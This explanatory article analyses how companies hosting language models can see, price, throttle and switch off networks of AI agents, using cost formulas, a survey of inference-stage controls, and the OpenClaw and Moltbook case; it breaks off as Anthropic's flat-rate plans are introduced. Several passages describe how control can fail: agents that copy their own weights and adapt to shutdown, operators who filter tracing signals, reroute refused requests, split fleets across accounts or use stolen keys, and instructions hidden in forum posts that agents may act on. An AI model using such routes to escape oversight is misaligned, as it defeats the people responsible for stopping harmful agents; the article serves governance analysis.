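# Hosted AI models as a point of control over networks of AI agents

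## How networks of AI agents are organised and what they depend on

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model chooses an action, and the program carries it out with software tools and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. An agent network consists of several agents that exchange messages, share tasks or copy themselves. People use agents to write software, browse the web and handle business correspondence, and some use them for fraud and computer break-ins.

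Most AI agents send text over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model they depend on on its own servers and charges for the service. The provider can monitor an agent's use of the model, set the price, and slow or end access, sometimes when nobody else knows who runs the agent or where. Whether ending access stops a whole network depends on how the network is laid out, where its model runs, and how easily its operators can switch providers.

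### One step of an agent

Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, runs on the user's own computer, and its code is public. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its cycle in detail. Suppose a user asks it to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The program puts this request into a longer text, the prompt, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools, the current folder and the limits on what the program may access. It sends the prompt to the provider's API, the interface through which programs reach a model on someone else's servers. The model then processes the prompt and produces output, a step called inference. The provider bills for both prompt and output by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word.

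The model's output may be a message to the user, which ends the turn, or it may name a tool and its settings, such as a command that prints the documentation file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the Codex program runs it on the user's machine, adds the command and its result to the history, and sends the full history back to the model for the next round. One user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

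Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, express this cycle in mathematical form. Let hₜ be the history at step t, π the decision rule that the language model supplies, and E the environment in which the tools work. In slightly simplified notation, the action a, the observation o and the next history are:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ)

A hosted model is one that the agent can reach only through a provider's servers. The provider computes π, and the operator's side usually does the rest. An agent that loses π keeps its tools and its whole history but cannot use them until it finds another model.

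An agent can be interrupted at more than one place. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and a program with access to a mail account sends the email. Closing that account stops the email whatever the model produces. Cutting the program's connection or cancelling its access to the model also stops it. Different people control the account, the connection and the access to the model, because the parts of an agent are in different places.

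| Part | What it does | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next action | The provider's servers, or the operator's machine if the model is local |
| Program | Runs the cycle and carries out the actions | The operator's computer or a rented server |
| Memory | Holds the history, notes and files | Mostly with the program |
| API key | Ties each request to a paying account | A settings file or similar store beside the program; the provider can cancel it |
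| Other credentials | Open mail, bank, code or cloud accounts | Beside the program; each outside service can cancel its own |
| Message channel | Carries text between agents | A shared folder, a chat service or a website, often a third party's |

Sometimes the provider hosts the agent's program as well as the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works inside a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI can halt both. Even in Codex, the provider can supply some tools, such as web search. But when the operator runs the program, the provider sees only the text that passes through its interface. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that the provider logs the input, output, time, session and account of each call. This log does not show what the program did with the output, or what it cut from the incoming material before sending it to the provider.

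Because Codex resends its history at every step, the memory mostly stays with the user. Its settings also let the user point it at any server that accepts the same request format. Changing providers can therefore be a small edit. However, providers reuse computation when a new prompt begins exactly as the last one did, and Bolin lists changing the model among the events that prevent this. OpenAI's server also encrypts the model's reasoning from earlier steps and the condensed record that replaces a long conversation. Other companies can't read these, so their models would presumably have to start without them.

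### Three layouts and their weak points

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the order of the steps. The distinction also applies to groups of agents. In some networks one program assigns the tasks, while others have no central program and consist of agents with different owners and instructions.

Commercial products commonly use a coordinating program with workers under it. The programmer Simon Willison was sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read how Anthropic built the research feature in Claude, where one agent plans the inquiry and others work alongside it. Willison's *Building effective agents*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier advice to developers, describes the general pattern, in which an orchestrator sends out several model calls, such as searches of different sources, and their results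 are then merged.

A coordinator can limit how much agents' errors grow. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. Errors grew 17.2-fold by the final output when agents worked side by side without checking one another, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. The effect on performance depended heavily on the task. Central coordination raised performance by 80.8 percent on financial reasoning that divides neatly into parts, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on step-by-step planning.

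Having a coordinator check the work improves it but also makes the other agents depend on the coordinator. If the coordinator stops, workers finish the pieces they hold and receive no more, so the coordinator is the component whose loss stops most agents. The coordinator usually needs a model too, and since one operator typically pays for the whole group, cancelling a single API key may stop the coordinator and workers together. Perez points out that a halted system still leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already on their way, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

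Agents with different owners can also interact on a shared platform. OpenClaw, an agent program, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, made this arrangement widely known in early 2026. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) draws on both to propose a form of decentralised research in which agents have roles and criticise each other's results, but no central program assigns the work.

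Most of the agents in such a network would stop if they lost the model service that most of their owners happen to have chosen. No one planned this dependence, and the owners may not know they share it. Shutting down the platform would end the agents' conversation, which may be enough to stop those that exist only to converse. Agents with other tasks could continue them, because each agent runs on a machine its owner controls and has its own key.

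The dependence is well documented for commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used products and found that almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Only the large model developers and Chinese companies ran their own. Staufer and colleagues say this shared reliance creates "potential single points of failure", through price changes, outages and declines in safety. They counted products as of the end of 2025, but not how many copies of each were running. They also left out the programs that individuals assemble for themselves, which make up much of an open platform's membership.

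In the remaining layout, agents spread by copying themselves from machine to machine. Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it with enough hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, discusses future systems that obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts at shutdown. Researchers call these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation, and experiments with self-spreading agents have tested parts of it on a small scale.

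If only the program spreads, and every copy calls a hosted model with the same key, revoking that key cuts off every copy from the model at once. If the copies use a stock of stolen keys, defenders can still cut them off this way, but it takes longer. If the model's weights spread with the program, there is no component whose loss stops most of the agents. Defenders then have to deal with each infected machine separately, and any machine they miss can start the spread again.

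### Open-weight does not mean local

Who may obtain a model's weights is a separate matter from whose computer runs them. People often confuse the two when they speak of "open models" as if all of them were beyond a provider's reach.

The owner of a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, keeps the weights private and serves the model from machines that it or its partners control. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people who use open-weight models buy access from a hosting company instead of downloading the weights. Chocron and colleagues name OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples of such companies. An agent uses these models much as it would any other hosted model, through an interface and a billed account that the hosting company can suspend. A local model is an open-weight model that runs without a provider, on the user's own machine or a hijacked machine.

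The hosted open-weight model is therefore an in-between case. A company that serves one can cut off a customer just as OpenAI can, but the cutoff is less final because the customer can use the same weights through a competing host or download them and run the model locally. A customer cut off from a closed model has to switch to a different model, which may be worse at the task or need new instructions.

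*The Closing Window* concludes that preventing people from running a dangerous local model could become effectively impossible once its weights are public, if the model is small enough to run on a group of computers that nobody monitors. It adds that authorities may still be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group has received them.

Operators still have reasons to stay with providers. Running a strong model takes money and engineering skill, and Chocron and colleagues observe that hosted services give all operators, including malicious ones, the best capabilities with the least trouble. Providers' control depends on that convenience and weakens as local models improve.

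### The case for keeping the model on the server

The argument that developers should use this dependence on purpose comes from Shevlane (2022), who proposed in *Structured Access* that developers of potentially dangerous models let people use the models without giving them copies. At the time, AI researchers mostly debated which papers, code and weights to publish. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, thought this framing too narrow, because a model is a tool that people can use as well as a file that they can copy. He compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

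His main argument is that partial disclosure does not work for tools with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information lets a user do only the good things. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use all of it, including the offensive replies.

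A developer who gives out copies of a model and later learns that it is dangerous cannot take them back, and recipients can pass them to others. If the model runs only on a server, the developer can monitor use, block people who break the rules, limit the number of requests, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Users have no local copy, so they cannot retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Shevlane also considered ways to protect software on users' own hardware, such as encrypting the weights or designing models to fail if altered, but judged that this would be difficult.

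Shevlane was writing about OpenAI's GPT-3, which mostly answered one request at a time. His argument for structured access is stronger for agents in one respect. A provider cannot take back a harmful answer once a person has it, but an agent must return to the provider at every step, so a refusal halfway through a task still matters. However, structured access governs only the model, and the operator keeps the agent's program, memory and credentials. Shevlane also recognised that controls on use fail if others can reproduce the system, since someone will then offer it without the controls. A comparable open-weight model from another company has nearly the same effect, and a developer cannot prevent that by guarding its own servers.

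One objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with products to sell. Shevlane replies that open release does not distribute this power, because it lets each user do as they like with the model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He also doubts that people with little power would gain most from unrestricted tools. For shared control, he looks to governments or independent bodies that set rules for access. His reply is sound, but it makes the case for structured access depend on outside rules that the provider cannot supply. Without those rules, the company can stop harmless agents as well as harmful ones without being accountable to anyone.

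### How many agents stop when one provider acts

A small formula, this reference's own illustration and not a published result, puts these dependencies together. Let s be the share of agents that use the provider in question, d the share of those that the provider correctly identifies and cuts off, and f the share of those cut off whose operators switch them to another model. Then the share of agents still running is

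1 − s × d × (1 − f)

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 agents, s = 0.6, d = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the provider serves 600 agents and identifies 480 of them. Half of those 480 move to another model and the other 240 stop, so 760 of the original 1,000 continue.

Of the three quantities, s is the easiest to estimate roughly, but even for s the evidence is limited. The Agent Index shows heavy reliance on three model families combined, but gives no usage share for any single provider.

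The value of d may be much lower than 0.8 because, as Chocron and colleagues explain, the victim of a harmful agent sees what it does but not which account is behind it, while the provider sees the account but not what the agent does outside the provider's systems. They propose that an authorised investigator plant a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a support message. The provider then searches its logs for that code within a narrow span of time to find the account. This works well against careless operators, but a careful one can use a filter to rewrite incoming text before it reaches the model. For those cases, the researchers build the signal into content that the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. They report reliable identification in their tests. The method still requires the provider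 to cooperate, the investigator to reach the agent, and the operator to be using a hosted model.

We have the least evidence about f. Users could explicitly choose among providers in 9 of the 30 products in the Agent Index, which suggests that some operators could switch by doing little more than changing a setting. By contrast, HubSpot's Breeze agents supported only OpenAI's models. These facts don't establish how many operators would switch after a cut-off, or how well their agents would work afterwards.

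The arithmetic shows why f deserves the most attention. The table holds s at 0.6 and compares the provider's imperfect identification with perfect identification.

| Share that switch (f) | Agents stopped if d = 0.8 | Agents stopped if d = 1 | Gain from perfect identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 600 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 360 | 450 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 150 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 60 | 12 |

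Better detection (d) stops another 120 agents when nobody switches, but only 12 when nine in ten switch (f = 0.9). The benefit of a larger market share (s) shrinks in the same way. Starting from f = 0.5 and d = 0.8, raising s by ten percentage points would stop 40 more agents, raising d by ten points would stop 30 more, and lowering f by ten points would stop 48 more. At f = 0.9, the gains from s and d fall to 8 and 6, while the gain from lowering f is still 48. With these values of s and d, the number of agents stopped is most sensitive to f once f passes 0.4.

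The formula treats agents as independent, which suits a platform with many owners better than it suits the other layouts. If all 1,000 agents took their tasks from one coordinator, a single correct identification could idle the whole group, unless the operator switched. If the agents spread by copying themselves, the 760 survivors would need to grow by only about 32 percent to restore the original number. The terms can also change together. Two providers that act at once cover a larger share of the agents, which raises s, and leave operators with fewer places to go, which lowers f, but neither company can close off a model that the operator has already downloaded.

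## What the company hosting a model can see, meter and switch off

A provider can cut off only the agents it recognises, so its power over a network depends on the traces that requests leave on its servers. An agent's request typically passes through a key check, a rate limit, automated screening, inference, a token count and a log, though the order varies and some stages overlap. At each stage the provider learns something different about a fleet (here, a group of agents under one operator).

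### One request on the provider's servers

Each request includes an API key, which the server uses to look up the account to bill and the models that account may use. Larger customers divide their accounts into workspaces with separate keys, and according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, each reply includes a label identifying the key's workspace. The key does not show how many agents use it or whether different accounts belong to the same fleet, so 1,000 agents sharing a key look to the provider like one busy customer, and a fleet that spreads its requests over 50 accounts looks like 50 customers.

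Next, the server compares the account's recent use with its rate limits. Anthropic caps requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model, and applies the caps with a method called a token bucket. The bucket holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens per second. If it holds b tokens and the account then sends nothing for t seconds, its new level is

min(B, b + r × t)

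Each request takes tokens out of the bucket, and the server rejects any request the bucket cannot cover. Agents that all send requests at once therefore hit the limit sooner than agents that spread them out. Because the limit covers the whole organisation, the provider can see the fleet's combined rate of use, but still not how many agents it contains.

Automated classifiers inspect the request, the reply or both for prohibited content. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the large vendors do this in quite different ways. Anthropic screens on its own servers and returns refusals in a form that the agent's program can recognise. Google lets developers set thresholds for four kinds of harmful content but doesn't let them change a few filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material. Amazon sells a configurable filter. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but developers have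 to call it separately, so one who intends harm can leave it out. However, OpenAI also keeps its own logs to look for abuse.

Screening works best when a single request reveals the misuse. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is suspicious by itself. A request to try one password on one server, or to write one friendly message to a stranger, may look harmless even if 999 other agents are sending the same request. The operator's program can also detect a refusal and send the text to another company's model.

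The server has to process the entire prompt, so the provider has access to everything the operator's program put into it. The provider may also have access to reasoning that the operator never receives. OpenAI, for example, gives customers only summaries of the reasoning its reasoning models produce before they answer. Ansari cautions that such reasoning does not always reflect the computation behind the answer.

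The hosting company can infer a good deal about how an account behaves from its token counts, without reading any text. Anthropic counts input, output and reasoning tokens separately, along with tokens reused from an earlier prompt. An account that sends 20,000 tokens every ten minutes, day and night, is unlikely to be a person typing. A large share of reused tokens suggests that many requests begin with the same text, as they would if a fleet of agents shared its instructions. But a legitimate customer-service system produces the same pattern as a fraudulent fleet, so token counts can flag an account for review but can't establish fraud.

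Finally, the server stores a record. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's standard period is 90 days, with a separate 60-day period for certain advanced models, including some Claude models it hosts. Stored content lets investigators ask questions nobody had thought of when the requests came in, such as which accounts wrote to the same victim.

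### When the provider does not keep the content

Some business customers have an agreement, usually called zero data retention, that the provider will not store their prompts and replies. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* points out that for firms bound by medical privacy law or attorney-client privilege, deleting the data after 30 days is no substitute for such an agreement.

The agreement removes the stored content but changes little else about how requests are handled. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and any provider has to count tokens to bill for them. A fleet of 1,000 agents would still show up as a large volume of requests, each of them screened. The provider loses the ability to compare the content of many requests afterwards. JetStream Security quotes Anthropic's argument that its most capable models need safeguards that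 work over "a retained window of usage data", because some misuse appears only as a pattern. The tracing method of Chocron and colleagues, in which the provider searches its logs for a planted code, would also fail unless the provider looked for the code as requests arrived.

Anthropic at first required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at their launch. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, AWS blocks requests to either model from customers who have not agreed to share data with its developer. Businesses objected to the retention requirement, and in September 2026 CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had given in less than three months after the launch.

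The change was narrower than that headline suggested. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists the 30-day retention requirement for the Fable and Mythos models, with exceptions only where Anthropic expressly authorises them. Anthropic offers eligible customers a temporary exception that lets them use the Fable models without retention in their internal applications. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will replace this exception, and customers will then store the data themselves or with certain cloud companies. CX Today describes a similar plan at OpenAI, Private Safety Processing, which would monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs.

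The provider gives these exceptions to businesses it has approved, so an anonymous fleet operator would have trouble getting one. The greater danger is probably a thief who uses an approved customer's key, or a reseller whose users the provider does not know. In both cases, the requests come from a trusted account and the provider has no stored text to examine.

### How well providers know their customers

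All four vendors in Ansari's survey tie requests to an authenticated account. This is a weaker check than a bank makes, because it shows that somebody has the right credentials but not that they opened the account. Anthropic's privacy policy provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances. OpenAI recommends that developers check the identity of their own users and leaves the checking to them. A company that builds a product on a hosted model usually has one account, so the provider records requests from all the product's users as that company's traffic.

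Ansari sees the rules against money laundering as a stronger template. Banks identify their customers, monitor individual transactions and report suspicious ones, under a system that more than 200 jurisdictions have built up over thirty years. The system shows that companies can make such checks on a very large scale, but it depends on international coordination to catch people who move their business elsewhere.

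Ansari acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. Companies that rent out computers for training run long jobs for a few large customers, whereas an inference provider receives many small requests, often from programs. Prompts also contain people's private thoughts and work, which makes monitoring them closer to intercepting communications than to reading bank records. Checking customers' identities when they open accounts intrudes less than reading every prompt. It would make dividing a fleet of agents among false customers harder, but would do little about keys stolen from real customers.

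### Twenty controls and their readiness

The survey covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models at the inference stage. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published it in September 2026 and based it on vendors' documentation from May. The detailed part covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI service, with a lighter look at Amazon Bedrock. Each control receives one of four ratings:

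- Currently deployable: a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially.
- Near-term: the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or expansion.
- Requires R&D: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the control exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the twenty controls fall into the first group, two into the second, two into the third and one into the last. Most of the fifteen are ordinary commercial functions that providers use for billing, security or managing capacity. Three of the five controls that are not ready would give outsiders cryptographic evidence of what a provider had run. A regulator could therefore fairly soon require providers to count and limit use, but it would largely have to trust their reports.

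Ansari also judged how well each control would hold up against adversaries of low, medium and high capability in four roles. The roles include users, who send requests to a service, and deployers, who run it. A deployer with the resources of a state can host models on its own machines. The five controls that matter most for a fleet can all be deployed now, but they differ in strength.

| Control | Low-capability user | Medium-capability user | High-capability user | State-level deployer |
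|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Account identity | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Access control | Adequate | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Adequate | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Off-switch | Adequate | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |

The first two rows differ in that no user can stop the provider from counting tokens, but a skilled user can make the provider attribute them to the wrong person. In the previous section's formula, accurate metering therefore does not by itself raise d, the share of a fleet that the provider identifies and cuts off.

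Ansari rated 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a low-capability user, 6 against a medium-capability user and 3 against a high-capability user. None was adequate against a state-level deployer, and 17 were inadequate. Most fail against such a deployer because it never sends its requests through the provider's servers. The state-level results therefore describe local models more than fleets of agents that rent a hosted model, and Ansari leaves these cases largely to export controls and controls built into hardware.

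The off-switch rating combines measures such as slowing an account, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and closing the whole platform. The evidence for them is uneven. Anthropic has a documented sequence from throttling to termination, but Ansari found no full list of criteria and no documented appeal process. For OpenAI, the survey relies on the company's notices of planned model retirements, which are weak evidence that it can stop a fleet at short notice. The account bans that providers have imposed on spies and fraudsters are better evidence.

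Ansari's ratings are judgements based on documents, and the survey did not test the controls against attackers. A second rater checked the readiness of seven controls, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven controls, changing one rating would move the first figure by about 0.13.

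Ansari alone rated the controls against adversaries, so the counts of 13, 6 and 3 are one researcher's estimate of how well they would work. At least one rating is puzzling, because Ansari considers token accounting inadequate against a low-capability deployer but partly effective against a medium-capability one. Ansari also searched the vendors' documents by keyword instead of reading them in full. The survey is still good evidence that the basic controls exist.

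### What a fleet costs

Metered pricing restrains a fleet without the provider having to identify it. Suppose an agent makes 144 calls a day, one every ten minutes, each with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, one call costs

(20,000 × $4 + 1,000 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.08 + $0.02 = $0.10

The agent then costs $14.40 a day, or $432 over 30 days, and a fleet of 1,000 costs $14,400 a day. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for long-running coding and office work. The same calls cost very different amounts on Anthropic's other models at late 2026 prices.

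| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One agent, one day | One agent, 30 days | 1,000 agents, one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $28.80 | $864 | $28,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $14.40 | $432 | $14,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $7.20 | $216 | $7,200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.36 | $10.80 | $360 |

These figures ignore caching, the discount that providers give when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the input price to reread such text, but charges extra to store it for either five minutes or an hour. The example agent calls every ten minutes, so it needs the one-hour storage, which costs double the input price. If 18,000 of its 20,000 input tokens stay the same and it stores them again every hour, its daily cost falls from $14.40 to $7.92.

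Caching saves much more on long tasks. An agent that resends its whole history, as Codex does, has a longer prompt at every step. If the prompt starts at p tokens and grows by k tokens per step, then n steps use

n × p + k × n × (n − 1) / 2

input tokens. With p = 5,000, k = 1,000 and n = 100, this comes to 5.45 million tokens, or $21.80 on Opus 5.5. With five-minute caching and no long pauses, the input would cost about $1.59. An operator who changes providers in the middle of a task loses this discount on the next call.

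### Rate limits and spending caps

According to Ansari's survey, Anthropic limits customers on its lowest tier to 30,000 input tokens a minute. The example agent uses 2,000 a minute on average, so a customer on that tier could run 15 of them. The agents would have to take turns, because two simultaneous calls need 40,000 tokens, which is more than the limit allows.

The limit has since risen. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, reported that Anthropic increased the lowest tier's limit for Opus models to 500,000 input tokens a minute in May 2026, after a deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity. That would be enough for 250 of the example agents. Anthropic now gives its lowest standard tier 2,000,000 input tokens a minute on Opus 5.5, enough for 1,000 agents, though new customers may start lower. Text that the server rereads from the cache does not count towards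 the limit, so the hourly caching described above would raise the number to 4,000 agents. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* explains that customers who buy the Claude Platform through Amazon's cloud get the same limits, because Anthropic manages the limits directly.

Anthropic uses rate limits to manage capacity as well as to reduce misuse. The limits loosen when the company obtains more chips, which makes them unreliable for restraining fleets of agents. The monthly spending caps on the same accounts are much tighter. The table shows how those caps apply to the example agent over a 30-day month, without caching.

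| Tier | Monthly cap | Agents on Opus 5.5 | Agents on Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 1 | 46 |
| Build | $1,000 | 2 | 92 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 462 | 18,518 |

On the Start tier, the rate limit would allow 1,000 Opus agents to run at once, but together they would spend $10 a minute and reach the monthly spending cap after 50 minutes. By then they would have made 5,000 calls, which could be enough for a short attack but not for a lasting network. After that, the server would reject their requests until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic moved the account to a higher tier.

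An operator could get around the cap by opening more accounts, which makes identity checks more important. Running 1,000 Opus agents for a month takes either 1,000 Start accounts, which requires many false identities, or three Scale accounts, which requires an account history that satisfies Anthropic. The same number of Haiku agents takes only 22 Start accounts, so spending caps restrain fleets that need a strong model much more than fleets that can use a weak one.

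### When the price deters

The price deters an operator who wants a profit only if an agent costs more than it earns. On Opus 5.5, the example agent has to earn more than ten cents per call after other expenses. If it commits fraud and finds one victim a month, it has to take more than $432 from that victim to make a profit. On Haiku it has to take more than $10.80, although a weaker model may find fewer victims. An operator who sends nine calls in ten to Haiku and the rest to Opus pays about $1.76 a day per agent.

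Metered pricing therefore works best against agents whose output is worth little, such as those that post spam or talk to each other for amusement. Flat monthly subscriptions remove the charge for each additional call, which led to a dispute over OpenClaw. An agent that earns more than its tokens cost, whether legitimate or criminal, could in principle pay its own bill indefinitely. Intelligence services do not need their agents to earn anything, and a government could easily afford to run 1,000 Opus agents for a year, which costs about $5.3 million at list price. Harmless customers pay the same price, so a provider that raised it to discourage abuse would drive some of them to competitors.

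Cost doesn't deter someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner gets the bill. Only the limits on the owner's account restrain the thief. A key from an otherwise idle Start account would support one Opus agent for a month, while one from a Scale account could support as many as 462. Customers can reduce this risk by setting lower limits for each workspace. A cautious thief may still escape notice, since ten agents add $144 a day to a Scale account, whose cap works out at more than $6,600 a day.

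Falling prices weaken the deterrent for everyone. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. At those prices the example agent would cost $54 a day, compared with $14.40 a day on the newer Opus 5.5. The price of a fixed level of ability may fall faster than prices within one product line, because a cheap new model can match an expensive old one. The research groups Epoch AI and MIT FutureTech disagree about how fast it falls, so it makes sense to calculate future costs at several rates.

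Let C be an agent's daily cost, v its daily earnings and g the factor by which prices fall each year. If v is less than C and nothing else changes, the agent breaks even after

ln(C / v) / ln(g)

years. An agent that costs $14.40 a day and earns $1.44 would break even after about 17 months if prices fell fivefold each year, after 12 months if they fell tenfold, and after 7 months if they fell fiftyfold. An operator whose task needs only Haiku does not have to wait, because Haiku already costs 36 cents a day.

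## OpenClaw and Moltbook, where many people's agents ran on a few companies' models

OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a free agent program that people run on their own computers. The owner writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Discord, and it can run commands, browse the web, manage files and send email. Moltbook, a forum where such agents post and comment while people look on, opened in late January 2026. Thousands of people each ran their own agents, but most of these agents used the same forum and relied on models from a small number of companies.

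### What ran on the owner's machine

The OpenClaw program runs locally, as described in *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*, a ranking by OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers. The model, however, is often hosted. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the owner's machine holds a folder of plain text files, with one for the agent's personality, one for its working rules, and others for its memory and installed add-ons. The agent's tools also run there and connect it to more than 50 messaging services.

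The program starts a round of work when a message arrives or a scheduled task is due. At the start of a session, it copies its text files into the prompt. If the task is to look at Moltbook, the program fetches posts from the website and adds them to the prompt. It then sends everything to the model, which may answer with a request to publish a comment. The program sends that comment to Moltbook with a key that identifies the agent there. This key is separate from the API key used to bill for the model.

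Visiting the forum therefore required two services that the agent's owner did not control, but the agent's other work required only the model. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that posting was a side activity for agents that had other jobs, such as writing code.

Zhang and colleagues found that, by default, OpenClaw carries out whatever tool request the model produces without asking for a second approval. Owners could add approval lists or confine the agent to part of the machine, but many did not. When they kept the defaults and used a hosted model, the provider's screening and the model's refusals were the main checks to stop a bad instruction from becoming a command on their computer.

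### How many agents there were

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents within days of opening. The cloud security company Wiz got into the forum's database and found that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Registration was free and had no rate limit. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune that he could register a million agents in minutes (Nolan 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). An agent could be registered without ever calling a model, so we can infer very little from the 1.5 million figure about how many agents a provider could have stopped.

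Counting the agents that wrote something is more useful. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that 38,830 agents had posted and 18,285 had commented by February 8. Some did both, so the total was between 38,830 and 57,115. *MoltNet* (2026) counted 148,335 in the first month. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that 184,909 had posted or commented by October 6. If the last two papers define activity in the same way, about four fifths of the agents active by October 6 had appeared in the first month.

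*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* puts the number of active agents at about 12 percent of the 1.5 million registrations. Moltbook's homepage later claimed more than 2.8 million agents, and the same count is less than 7 percent of that total.

Even the active accounts were not all agents. A person could publish a post with a simple script, and the forum had no way to detect it. Most accounts also did little. In *MoltNet*'s data, 85.6 percent of agents took part in only one of the forum's communities, and only 2.9 percent of interacting pairs commented on each other. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found that over 80 percent of the shared links led back to Moltbook's own pages.

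OpenClaw's own telemetry showed more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, far fewer than the number of forum accounts that had posted by then. A gap is expected because one installation can hold several accounts, and some accounts belonged to other programs or to people. To a provider, the network probably looked like tens of thousands of customers at most, many of whom used their agents mainly for things other than the forum.

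### The exposed database

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that he had not written a line of its code and that AI had built it from his design. The forum kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A website built this way normally contains a visible key to its database, which is harmless if the database has rules limiting what each visitor can read and change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so anyone who found the key could read and rewrite almost everything in it.

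Wiz found 1.5 million login tokens (the secret strings agents used to sign in to the forum), about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. It contacted the forum's operator at 21:48 UTC on January 31 and reported the fault at 22:06. The operator secured the login tokens at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13 the next day. Wiz then discovered that outsiders could still rewrite posts and confirmed it by changing one. The operator blocked this at 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables by 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently.

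The exposure made Moltbook a second point of control, besides the model companies. Whoever controlled the database could have silenced every agent on the forum at once. They could also have put the same text in front of all the agents, which no model provider can easily do. As Roytburg (2026) explains in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, this is dangerous because the agents read posts as part of their work, and an agent may act on an instruction hidden in a post with all the access its owner has given it.

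A stolen login token let an intruder post as someone's agent but did not give access to the agent's model. However, some of the private messages contained OpenAI API keys. These had leaked on the forum, but only their owners or OpenAI could cancel them. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found leaked API keys in their data.

Moltbook's operator and the model provider also had different information. The operator could read and delete what each account wrote, but could not see what the agent did on its owner's machine. The provider could read the prompt, including the agent's private files and its other tasks, but usually saw only agents that used its own models. In March 2026 Meta bought the forum, and Moltbook's two founders joined Meta's AI research unit, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026). This gave a company that develops its own models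 control of a forum used by agents running on other companies' models.

### How Anthropic moved outside agents off its flat-rate plans

Anthropic, whose Claude models were popular with OpenClaw users, charged developers for each token through the API and charged subscribers a flat fee, from $20 to $200 a month, to use Claude up to certain limits. The subscriptions were meant for Anthropic's own applications, such as the coding program Claude Code, but outside programs could also use Claude under the flat fee by using a subscriber's login.

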